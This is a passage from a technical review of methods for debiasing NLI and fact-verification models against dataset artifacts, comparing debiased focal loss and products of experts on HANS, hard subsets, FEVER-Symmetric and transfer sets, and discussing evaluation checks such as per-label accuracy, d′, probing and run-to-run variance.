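| Training data, main model | Test set | Cross-entropy (%) | Debiased focal loss (%) | Product of experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5 (86.0) | 64.0 (83.1) | 66.3 (86.5) |
| SNLI, BERT | SNLI hard | 80.5 (90.5) | 83.0 (89.6) | 82.2 (90.1) |
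| SNLI, InferSent | SNLI hard | 68.9 (84.2) | 73.1 (73.5) | 73.7 (80.4) |
| MNLI, BERT | Mismatched hard | 77.6 (84.5) | 78.9 (84.9) | 79.2 (84.9) |
| MNLI, InferSent | Mismatched hard | 56.5 (70.0) | 59.1 (61.1) | 59.1 (65.9) |
| MNLI, BERT | Matched hard | 76.6 (84.4) | 77.4 (83.7) | 78.0 (84.6) |
| MNLI, InferSent | Matched hard | 57.0 (70.0) | 57.9 (60.8) | 59.4 (66.0) |
| MNLI, BERT | HANS | 61.9 (84.5) | 69.3 (84.0) | 66.3 (84.2) |

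Debiased focal loss beat cross-entropy on every out-of-distribution test, by 0.8 to 7.5 points. RUBi, the masking method from visual question answering, gained at most 1.6 points and gained nothing on HANS. Only the HANS results in the table are averages over several runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### FEVER-Symmetric

Debiased focal loss gained most on FEVER-Symmetric, but it lost 2.9 points on ordinary FEVER data. The product of experts gained more on the symmetric set and also slightly raised ordinary accuracy. The scores are consistent with a test set of 717 pairs, the number that Schuster and colleagues generated. At that size, the product of experts' 2.2-point lead is only 16 examples, too few to rank the two methods. Debiased focal loss's gain over cross-entropy is 54 examples, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

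Schuster and colleagues had already tried reweighting FEVER without a bias-only model. As Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe it, their method finds short word sequences associated with one label, then optimises the weights of the training examples to balance those sequences across the labels. BERT trained this way scored 61.6 per cent on the symmetric set, slightly less than BERT trained with a small claim-only classifier as the bias-only model.

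Even after debiasing, BERT was about 20 points less accurate on the symmetric set than on ordinary data. Part of that gap probably comes from the model still relying on the claim. The test pairs may also be harder than ordinary Wikipedia evidence, because people wrote them by hand with altered facts.

### The hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI

The SNLI hard subset contains 3,261 of the 9,824 test pairs, so the overall and hard accuracies together determine accuracy on the easy part:

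| SNLI accuracy (%) | BERT, easy | BERT, hard | InferSent, easy | InferSent, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.5 | 80.5 | 91.9 | 68.9 |
| Product of experts | 94.1 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Debiased focal loss | 92.8 | 83.0 | 73.8 | 73.1 |

With debiased focal loss, InferSent was almost equally accurate on the easy and hard examples, so it no longer benefited from the artifact. But this was mostly because its accuracy fell by 18 points on the easy examples, while it rose by only 4 on the hard ones. The product of experts did just as well on the hard examples and scored 10 points higher on the easy ones. Debiased focal loss probably hurt InferSent this much because the easy examples also contain real inferences, which InferSent has to learn from SNLI, whereas BERT brings some of that knowledge from pretraining.

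We can also use these figures to estimate roughly when the method helps. If the three labels were equally common and the hypothesis carried no information about them, a hypothesis-only classifier would be right on a third of the examples, and the other two thirds would count as hard. Assuming accuracy on easy and hard examples stayed the same, debiased focal loss would raise BERT's accuracy on such data by about 0.8 points and lower InferSent's by about 3, while the product of experts would raise InferSent's by about 0.5. So with debiased focal loss at γ = 2, the weaker model could do worse than with cross-entropy even when the hypothesis alone no longer helped predict the label.

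Gains on MNLI were smaller because its hypothesis artifacts are weaker than SNLI's, which leaves less bias to remove. BERT's accuracy rose from 77.6 to 78.9 per cent on the mismatched hard subset and from 76.6 to 77.4 on the matched one. InferSent again lost much of its ordinary accuracy, about 9 points on both sets.

All the MNLI figures above come from development data. Access to the official test labels was limited, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues submitted only their best method, the product of experts, and debiased focal loss has no score on the official hard subsets. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on those subsets from 75.8 to 76.8 per cent for mismatched data and from 75.9 to 76.8 per cent for matched data, while overall accuracy barely changed.

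### HANS

Replacing cross-entropy with debiased focal loss raised accuracy on HANS from 61.9 to 69.3 per cent, averaged over four runs. The standard deviation between runs was 1.9 points with cross-entropy and 0.2 with debiased focal loss, so the improvement is clear. All of the improvement came from the non-entailment examples, and accuracy on the entailment examples fell. HANS suits the method unusually well, because three of the bias-only model's features are the three rules that HANS was written to test.

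Clark and colleagues got almost the same result with a weight of 1 − p_b, which is debiased focal loss at γ = 1. Their BERT model's accuracy rose from 62.4 to 69.2 per cent, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2 to 83.5. They used a frozen linear bias-only model, so the gain doesn't depend on joint training or on one design.

The benefit of down-weighting seems to depend on the main model. When Clark and colleagues trained a recurrent network instead of BERT, the same weights raised its HANS score only from 50.6 to 52.9 per cent, and a product of experts reached 53.7. Down-weighting the overlap examples removes a reason to use the shortcut, but the model still needs to know enough syntax to do better, and a network that learns all its syntax from MNLI may not know enough.

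Comparing HANS scores between studies is risky, because BERT's accuracy before debiasing varies by more than debiasing improved it. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times and averaged 52 per cent on HANS; they cite an earlier average of 57. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4. All these models scored about 84 per cent on MNLI, as did the baseline of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which scored 61.9 on HANS. A debiased model from one laboratory can therefore score about the same as an ordinary model from another, so only gains within a study are informative.

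### Debiasing against two artifacts

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether removing one artifact helps with another. They trained BERT on MNLI with a bias-only model for the hypothesis, one for word overlap, or both. They then evaluated each version on both tests, using the mismatched hard subset.

| Artifact targeted | Debiased focal loss, hard (%) | Debiased focal loss, HANS (%) | Product of experts, hard (%) | Product of experts, HANS (%) |
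|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 77.6 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis wording | 78.9 | 60.6 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Word overlap | 77.7 | 69.3 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.4 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Debiasing with a hypothesis-only model did not improve HANS accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, which may be noise because the drop is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation between runs. The lack of improvement makes sense, because a pair that fits the word-overlap rule keeps a high weight if its hypothesis has no words that hint at the label.

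Debiasing against overlap improved results on the hard subset by only 0.1 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement, which they attribute to a powerful bias-only model.

The joint version kept nearly all the gain on HANS and a little over half the gain on the hard subset, and overall MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5 per cent. Some loss was likely, because averaging in a second model weakens the correction whenever only one artifact is present. The product of experts scored 1.7 points higher on HANS with both bias-only models than with the overlap model alone, but its standard deviation of 1.2 makes that difference uncertain.

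### Transfer to other datasets

Each test so far targets a specific artifact. To see whether debiasing helps more generally, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other evaluation sets. For sets with only two labels, they merged the model's predictions to match.

| Test data | Content | Cross-entropy (%) | Change with debiased focal loss | Change with product of experts |
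|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | Science questions | 67.6 | +1.7 | +3.8 |
| FN+ | Paraphrases | 53.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| SPR | Participants' roles in events | 59.9 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| ADD1 | One added adjective | 87.3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions on Quora | 67.8 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| DPR | Pronouns | 49.5 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| JOCI | Common-sense inferences | 50.1 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| SICK | Caption-like sentences | 57.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
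| GLUE | Diagnostic examples | 54.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| MPE | Several premises at once | 69.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| MNLI mismatched | Five genres absent from MNLI's training data | 74.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| MNLI matched | The five genres in MNLI's training data | 74.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Debiased focal loss gained between 0.7 and 1.7 points on ten of the twelve datasets. The consistency of the gains is more convincing than the size of any one of them. On ADD1, for example, 1.5 points is six examples out of 387. The gain on DPR means little because the dataset has two labels and all the models scored close to 50 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve.

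These gains also required labelled data from the target datasets, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned γ on each dataset's development set. Each half of MNLI was the development data for the other, and the mismatched half was also used for GLUE. The candidate values included 0.4, which is close to ordinary training, so tuning could nearly switch debiasing off on datasets where it hurt performance. Cross-entropy had no comparable setting. The results therefore show what debiasing can add for someone who has a labelled sample of the new data, which they could also use for fine-tuning.

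Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected no gain on MNLI, because its artifacts resemble those of SNLI and a model that ignores them does worse. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* cites an earlier finding that MNLI was the only dataset to share some of SNLI's hypothesis artifacts. SICK doesn't quite fit this explanation, because debiased focal loss gained 0.9 points on it even though Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI ranked the labels as well on SICK as on MNLI.

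With InferSent, debiased focal loss beat cross-entropy on ten of the twelve sets, with an average relative gain of 2.6 per cent. The product of experts gained 3.4 per cent on average, while two adversarial methods lost 2.4 per cent on average. More than half of the average gain for debiased focal loss came from SPR, where accuracy rose from 41.3 to 48.0 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two labels. The tuning was also more extensive, with γ values as low as 0.02 and a second hyperparameter that scaled the bias-only model's loss.

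In a similar test by an outside group, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network on SNLI and averaged its accuracy over 14 other test sets, tuning settings on validation data from the same sources. They tested a product of experts and an instance weighting based on a hypothesis-only model's predictions, but not debiased focal loss.

| Method | SNLI (%) | Average of 14 test sets (%) |
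|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| Instance weighting | 75.4 | 49.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| Product of experts | 71.3 | 52.7 |

Weighting raised the average score on the 14 datasets by only half a point and lowered the SNLI score by four points. The product of experts raised the average by 3.3 points and lowered the SNLI score by eight. Both gains are small compared with the effect of a better encoder, since ordinary BERT averaged 62.2 per cent on the same datasets.

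### Debiased focal loss against the product of experts

With BERT, debiased focal loss did clearly better than the product of experts on HANS, by 3 points. It was also 0.9 points ahead on the hard subset of SNLI, a difference of 28 examples, and gained more on eight of the ten transfer sets where both methods helped. The product of experts did better on FEVER-Symmetric, both hard subsets of MNLI and most of the InferSent tests. It also lost less in-distribution accuracy in every experiment except one, where the two methods tied.

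Re-runs support the gains over cross-entropy but not all of the original ranking of methods. Mendelson and Belinkov, one of whom co-wrote the original paper, averaged five runs and got 62.1 per cent on FEVER-Symmetric with debiased focal loss and 61.9 with a product of experts. Debiased focal loss was also 0.4 to 0.5 points ahead on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI. Xiong and colleagues, who were not involved in the original work, got 62.0 per cent on FEVER-Symmetric with an uncalibrated product of experts. The original 66.3 now looks like a lucky run, and the two methods are probably about equal on that test.

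Stronger down-weighting is unlikely to explain the HANS result, because the reweighting by Clark and colleagues did as well with γ at 1 as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did with γ at 2. Clark and colleagues' reweighting also beat their own product of experts, which scored 67.9. They noticed that BERT's results varied a lot between runs and suggested that the more complex ensemble methods might add to the instability.

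Errors in the bias-only model are another possible cause. The product of experts uses that model's probabilities for all three labels, but the overlap features do not distinguish neutral from contradiction. After Xiong and colleagues calibrated their overlap model, the product of experts reached 70.7 per cent on HANS, higher than either reweighting result. The experiments differ, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that poor probabilities had limited the product of experts.

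On FEVER, debiased focal loss reduced ordinary accuracy, but the product of experts did not. The dataset's unequal label frequencies may explain the difference, because debiased focal loss with a γ of 2 overcorrects for them, while a product of experts ideally cancels them.

### Scores of newer models

Better pretraining raised overall accuracy soon after InferSent (2017) and BERT (2018), but *HypoNLI* found that two stronger encoders from 2019, XLNet and RoBERTa, were still weaker on examples that go against the hypothesis artifacts. InferSent scored above 95 per cent on the paper's easy examples and below 60 per cent on its hard ones, which are tougher than those of Gururangan and colleagues.

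Large language models do much better on HANS, even without fine-tuning on MNLI. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the sentence pairs with a plain instruction, and it scored 82 per cent on HANS and 91 per cent on MNLI. They cite 75 per cent on HANS for the older ChatGPT-3.5. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably score well above 82 per cent, but nobody seems to have published their HANS or hard-subset scores.

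A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better inference. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning. Accuracy rose to 87 per cent on HANS but fell to 75 per cent on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, and the model rejected entailment more often. This helps on HANS, where the difficult examples are the non-entailed ones, but hurts elsewhere. Heavy down-weighting of overlap examples could raise HANS accuracy in the same way.

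Even recent small models remain close to chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters scored 52.3 per cent when prompted with a few examples. Amplifying a few attention heads that process long-distance grammatical links raised this to 54.9. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained small "student" models on MNLI to imitate larger "teacher" models. The students scored about 82 per cent on MNLI, but on HANS a small DeBERTa-v3 model scored 52.3 per cent and a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 51.7. Those scores are no better than BERT's in re-runs from the same period.

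### Whether reweighting still adds anything

Debiased focal loss does not apply when a model answers from a prompt, because there is no training set to reweight. It could still help developers who fine-tune a small model for speed or cost, and the HANS scores above suggest that those models need some form of debiasing.

The clearest recent evidence concerns the product of experts and comes from *UNMASK*, which searches for shortcuts automatically and builds the bias-only model from those it finds. With BERT, this method raised HANS accuracy from 52.4 to 63.8 per cent and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.6 to 83.7. The gain of 11 points is larger than any in the 2020 experiments, but the baseline was lower, and the final accuracy was only 2 points above that of the ordinary BERT of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. On the non-entailment examples with shuffled word overlap, accuracy rose from 9.5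 to 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

Kannangara and Dutta tested a different kind of weight on newer architectures. A language model paraphrases each training example several times, and the example counts for less if the teacher's prediction changes between the paraphrases. The student trains on all the versions.

| HANS accuracy (%) | DeBERTa-v3 | Qwen2.5 |
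|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| With paraphrases, equal weights | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| With paraphrases, unequal weights | 61.5 | 55.0 |

For DeBERTa-v3, almost all of the gain came from the paraphrases, and the weights added half a point. For Qwen2.5, the weights added about 2 points, though the standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.7. More data also helped, and with 50,000 training examples the weighted method reached 68.2 per cent with DeBERTa-v3 and 66.2 per cent with Qwen2.5. The weights were mild, with an effective sample size of at least 95 per cent of the data, compared with 37 per cent in the earlier worked example of debiased focal loss. We can therefore infer little from these results about how a sharper weight from a bias-only model would perform on current small models, which still seems to be untested.

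### Artifacts in newer data

Language models now generate much of the data that crowd workers used to write, and the artifacts in that data have become stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral a third of the SNLI training premises and the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96 per cent accuracy on the new data, compared with 72 per cent on SNLI.

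The models repeat the same words far more than people do. GPT-4 used "swimming" in 16,281 hypotheses, 92 per cent of them contradictions, because swimming in a pool rules out most of the activities in photo captions. In Mistral's data, 99 per cent of the hypotheses containing the capitalised word "There" were entailed. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60 per cent accuracy on each of the three datasets, but on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label.

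Data written by GPT-4 has some of the same artifacts as the human-written SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88 per cent on the GPT-4 data, higher than its score on SNLI itself. Shortcuts learned from human-written data may therefore still work when a model is tested on data from a language model.

The link between word overlap and entailment seems to have changed less. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 to write new examples in the style of MNLI. Full overlap was about twice as common in the new data, but 92 per cent of the overlapping pairs were entailed, compared with 90 per cent in MNLI. Further training on this data did not consistently lower accuracy on HANS. When Zhang and Pavlick selected examples so that every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the non-entailed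 overlap examples fell towards zero.

Some dataset builders now routinely check for hypothesis artifacts. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a Hebrew dataset whose hypotheses come partly from a language model, and validates it in part with two hypothesis-only classifiers, one based on single words and the other on a pretrained encoder. Many of the dataset's contradictions are lightly edited copies of entailed hypotheses, which should contain fewer artifacts than sentences written from scratch.

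Debiased focal loss is poorly suited to data with very strong artifacts. Suppose a calibrated hypothesis-only model gives one label a probability of 0.95 on every example and splits the rest equally. With γ at 2, 95 of every 100 examples get a weight of 0.0025 and the other five get 0.95, so those five account for about 95 per cent of the total weight. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 labels in each dataset and disagreed with 6 to 16 per cent of them. A wrong label will usually conflict with the artifact, so many of the examples with the highest weights could be mislabelled. For data like this, filtering or rewriting the hypotheses before training is probably safer than reweighting the examples.

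## Testing whether the trained model still relies on the artifact

A higher score on HANS or a hard subset doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the artifact. The model may just be less likely to predict the label that the artifact suggests, or it may have switched to another shortcut. Several checks can help distinguish these cases, and the easiest needs only the predictions the evaluator already has.

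### Accuracy by label

The overall HANS score can hide a trade between entailment and non-entailment. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report both for each version of the overlap rule, averaged over four runs of BERT:

| HANS accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, same words | 96.4 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Entailment, unbroken stretch | 99.7 | 94.3 | 98.6 |
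| Entailment, complete phrase | 99.0 | 90.9 | 97.2 |
| Non-entailment, same words | 48.9 | 71.1 | 59.2 |
| Non-entailment, unbroken stretch | 7.2 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Non-entailment, complete phrase | 20.1 | 50.2 | 36.1 |

With debiased focal loss, average accuracy rose from 25 to 49 per cent on non-entailed examples and fell from 98 to 90 per cent on entailed ones. The model still relied on the overlap rule, since it misclassified three quarters of the non-entailed examples in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

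Most of the answers that the model switched from "entailment" to "non-entailment" had been wrong. Random switching can't explain these figures, because the model would lose 8 points on entailment if it switched about 8.5 per cent of its "entailment" answers at random, and that would raise non-entailment accuracy only to about 32 per cent.

That still doesn't require better inference. An ordinary model may already give non-entailed pairs a slightly lower entailment score than entailed ones, but not low enough to change its answer. A stricter threshold for answering "entailment" would then correct many errors at little cost. Signal detection theory separates the threshold from the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It measures that ability as

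d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of entailed pairs that the model calls entailment, and F is the share of non-entailed pairs that it calls entailment. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the scores for both kinds of pair follow normal curves of equal width, moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. The accuracies above give these values:

| d′ | Cross-entropy | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
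|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| Unbroken stretch | 1.31 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Complete phrase | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.56 |

Debiased focal loss has a lower d′ than cross-entropy in every row. On this estimate, a stricter threshold could account for the whole gain on HANS. If an ordinary BERT's threshold were set so that it got 84.8 per cent of the entailed same-word pairs right, it would get about 77 per cent of the non-entailed ones right, compared with 71 per cent for the debiased model.

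The estimate is rough because accuracies close to 100 per cent make d′ sensitive to a handful of errors, and because each row mixes five sentence types of very different difficulty, so the scores are unlikely to follow normal curves. An evaluator could easily run a direct test by raising the ordinary model's threshold until its entailment accuracy matches the debiased model's, then comparing the two on non-entailment. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues don't report this comparison.

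Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, found a similar pattern using weights of 1 − p_b and a different kind of bias-only model. On the complete-phrase examples, non-entailment accuracy rose from 14.5 to 42.3 per cent, while entailment accuracy fell from 99.4 to 92.8 per cent. By these figures, d′ fell from 1.45 to 1.27.

Such a shift may occur because most high-overlap training pairs are entailed, so down-weighting them makes entailment rarer in the weighted data. Clark and colleagues guarded against this by giving entailment and non-entailment examples equal total weight, and their reweighted BERT still gained about 7 points on HANS. But this balancing can't rule out a shift that affects only high-overlap pairs.

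The method of converting three labels to two also affects results on HANS. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI* that a three-way model guessing at random predicts non-entailment more often than entailment, because two of its three labels count as non-entailment. Utama and colleagues compare the entailment probability with the larger of the other two. Comparing it with their sum would produce more non-entailment answers. If the probabilities are 0.4 for entailment and 0.3 for each of the others, using the larger gives "entailment" and using the sum gives "non-entailment". An evaluator should therefore use the same rule for every model.

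Bhargava and colleagues also tested which label a model defaults to when it is unsure. They took MNLI training examples on which BERT had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30 per cent of the content words. Accuracy rose by 18 points on entailment and fell by 29 on contradiction, even though the insertions reduced word overlap. These ordinary models evidently defaulted to entailment. Running the same test on a debiased model would show whether its default had changed.

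### Correlation with the bias-only model's loss

If a model relies on an artifact, its loss should tend to be high and low on the same examples as a bias-only model's loss. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore computed the Pearson correlation between each model's per-example losses and those of the bias-only model. Models trained with debiased focal loss or the product of experts both had lower correlations than models trained the ordinary way. Of the two methods, the product of experts had the lower correlation on MNLI and debiased focal loss had the lower correlation on HANS. In each case, the method with the lower correlation also had the higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

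This check doesn't need a special test set and can use ordinary MNLI data. On HANS, it adds little to the accuracy by label, because an overlap model should have a low loss on nearly all the entailed pairs and a high loss on nearly all the others. The correlation therefore mainly reflects the difference in the main model's average loss between the two labels.

A lower correlation isn't always better. If a model has learned to predict against the artifact, its loss is higher on examples that fit the artifact, which pushes the correlation below zero. A model that follows the shortcut on some examples and opposes it on others could have a correlation near zero while still relying on the artifact. Wrong labels, however, tend to conflict with both the artifact and the correct inference, so they raise both losses and produce a positive correlation even in a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

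A few confident mistakes also have a large influence on Pearson correlation. The loss is 6.9 when the correct label has a probability of 0.001, ten times the loss at 0.5. Debiasing that only made the model less confident could therefore change the correlation without changing any predicted labels. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the losses, would be less sensitive to this.

### How the test set was made

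Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues built their MNLI hard subsets from examples that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier gets wrong, and their bias-only model also receives only the hypothesis. The two classifiers differ in design but probably learn many of the same word patterns. Debiased focal loss therefore gives the most weight to training examples similar to those in the hard subsets, which makes the test partly circular.

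Hard subsets also reward overcorrection, so they are a poor basis for choosing γ as well. On these subsets, a model that rejected the fastText classifier's label and guessed between the other two would be right half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among all three. A debiased model could gain part of this advantage without getting better at comparing the premise and hypothesis.

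FEVER-Symmetric avoids this problem because no classifier chose its examples. For NLI, an evaluator can define the hard subset with a classifier quite different from the bias-only model and check whether the gain remains. The evaluator can also weight the test examples by 1/p_b, as when choosing γ.

Utama and colleagues split the MNLI development set into easy and hard parts twice, once with a classifier for word overlap and once with one for hypothesis wording. They then tested ten BERT models that had each trained on only 2,000 examples and relied heavily on shortcuts. On the overlap split, the models scored 79 to 85 per cent on the easy part and 56 to 59 per cent on the hard part. On the hypothesis split, they scored 72 to 77 per cent on the easy part and 48 to 50 per cent on the hard part. Some of each gap may reflect real differences in difficulty, but comparing the gaps before and after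 debiasing would show whether a method that narrowed one had widened the other.

### Variation between runs

The same training procedure can produce models that differ greatly on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier changed. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the MNLI development set, but their accuracy on the non-entailment examples of HANS varied widely:

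| HANS non-entailment examples | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Unbroken stretch | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Complete phrase | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

On pairs with the subject and object swapped, one of the sentence types in the first row, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across runs. Comparing one ordinary run with one debiased run could therefore show a large gain even if the debiasing method has no effect.

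This variation comes from the models, not the choice of test examples. With 5,000 same-word examples, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, compared with the 12 observed. On ordinary test sets, the choice of examples can cause most of the variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited test set.

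If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, a comparison needs about a dozen runs per method for a 10-point gain to be twice its standard error. With four runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 8.5 points. Four runs are enough to detect the gains that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report. On the same-word examples, debiased focal loss gained 22 points, with a standard error of about 3.

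With debiased focal loss, the overall HANS score had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across runs, while the standard deviations were 4 to 5 points for the entailment scores and 3 to 9 for the non-entailment scores. If these six scores had varied independently, the overall standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points. Runs that scored higher on one label must therefore have scored lower on the other, which is what we would expect if the runs differed mainly in their threshold for predicting "non-entailment".

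A mean can also mislead when runs fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses later work on the same 100 models, which found that models that use syntax and models that treat a sentence as a bag of words lie in separate regions of low loss. Evaluators should report every run as well as the mean, since debiasing could work by moving more runs into the better group.

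Repeating runs doesn't remove differences between implementations. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary BERT with two training programs. One gave 54 per cent on HANS over three runs, and the other gave 69 per cent over 16 runs of four epochs, about the same as debiased focal loss. MNLI accuracy was about 84 per cent with both. They found that longer fine-tuning improved HANS accuracy while barely changing MNLI accuracy in the larger models. The evaluator should therefore train an ordinary baseline for as long as the debiased model, then check whether training the baseline for longer closes the gap.

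### Reading the artifact from the encoder

The checks so far concern predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiasing also removes the artifact from the model's internal representation. They took the vector that BERT passes to its final classifier, froze the encoder, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict one of three properties from that vector:

- whether the hypothesis or claim contains a negative word, from a list of 27;
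- whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis;
- whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

Each probing dataset was balanced so that half the examples had the property. A probe that found no information about the property would therefore be right about half the time.

Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may reach a high score only after a lot of training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. The probe trains on a small portion of the data and predicts the next portion, and each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. The probe then trains on both portions and predicts the next, and so on to the end. Compression compares the total with the cost of sending the labels without a probe:

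C = L_uniform / L_online

With two equally likely labels, L_uniform is one bit per example. A compression of 1 means the probe does not shorten the code, and a higher value means the property is easier to extract. A compression of 4 corresponds to a quarter of a bit per example.

The table compares ordinary BERT with BERT trained using debiased focal loss. The bias-only model was trained together with the main model. Its input was the overlap features for the first four rows and only the hypothesis or claim for the rest. Figures are averages over five random seeds. For the overlap properties, the out-of-distribution test is the relevant non-entailment part of HANS. For negative words, it is the hard subset or FEVER-Symmetric.

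| Training data and property | Compression, ordinary | Compression, debiased | Test accuracy, ordinary (%) | Test accuracy, debiased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same words | 3.2 | 4.0 | 38.9 | 67.4 |
| MNLI, unbroken stretch | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 28.4 |
| SNLI, same words | 4.6 | 5.8 | 48.4 | 69.1 |
| SNLI, unbroken stretch | 5.4 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 21.0 |
| SNLI, negative words | 3.5 | 5.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
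| MNLI, negative words | 2.4 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| FEVER, negative words | 3.0 | 3.0 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Debiasing improved accuracy in every row and made the artifact easier to extract in all but the last, where compression barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning had already made the artifact much easier to extract. For same-word pairs in MNLI, compression was 1.4 with random weights, 1.9 after pretraining, 3.2 after fine-tuning and 4.0 with debiasing. Debiasing also raised the probe's accuracy from 88.8 to 92.6 per cent.

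Mendelson and Belinkov then varied the strength of debiasing within one method by training models on MNLI using debiased focal loss with γ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. This time, the bias-only model used no hand-made features. Compression rose with γ for both overlap properties. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different methods, because the models differ in little except how their training examples were weighted.

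Across methods the evidence is weaker. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated each method's gain in out-of-distribution accuracy with the compression of its representation:

| Property | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Same words | 0.75 | 0.36 | n/a |
| Unbroken stretch | 0.67 | 0.63 | n/a |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models. None is significant at the 5 per cent level on its own, although the 0.75 for same-word pairs in SNLI comes close. There are also exceptions among the individual models. On SNLI, debiased focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT lowered compression for same-word pairs from 4.6 to 4.1 but raised accuracy on HANS from 48.4 to 55.7 per cent.

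The probe might have been detecting the model's predicted label, which is related to the artifact. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this by probing examples of each label separately, and the trend did not change. They also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. The debiased models' average compression was usually only slightly above that of ordinary BERT, so their representations had not become much richer in general.

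They conclude that these methods make predictions less biased but are a poor way to get unbiased representations. In their view, this is not necessarily a fault, because a model may need to represent negative words to generalise well. The same is true of overlap, since a model must detect that a hypothesis repeats the premise to learn when that repetition is misleading. A model with high compression may therefore be using the artifact, correcting for it or predicting against it. Because the probe only shows what information is available to the final classifier, finding out how the model uses that information requires testing its behaviour.

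### Planting a second shortcut

A model that passes every test for the targeted artifact may have switched to another one. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested for this with six artificial datasets, each containing two independent shortcuts. The study debiased BERT against one shortcut and left the other hidden. One of its methods is debiased focal loss with γ = 1, except that it divides the loss by the total weight in the batch.

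In one task, a model has to judge whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The known shortcut was the verb "hate", which was replaced with "like" in entailed pairs and with "love" in the others. The hidden shortcut was an added opening phrase, such as "What we think", which was the same in both sentences only if the label was entailment.

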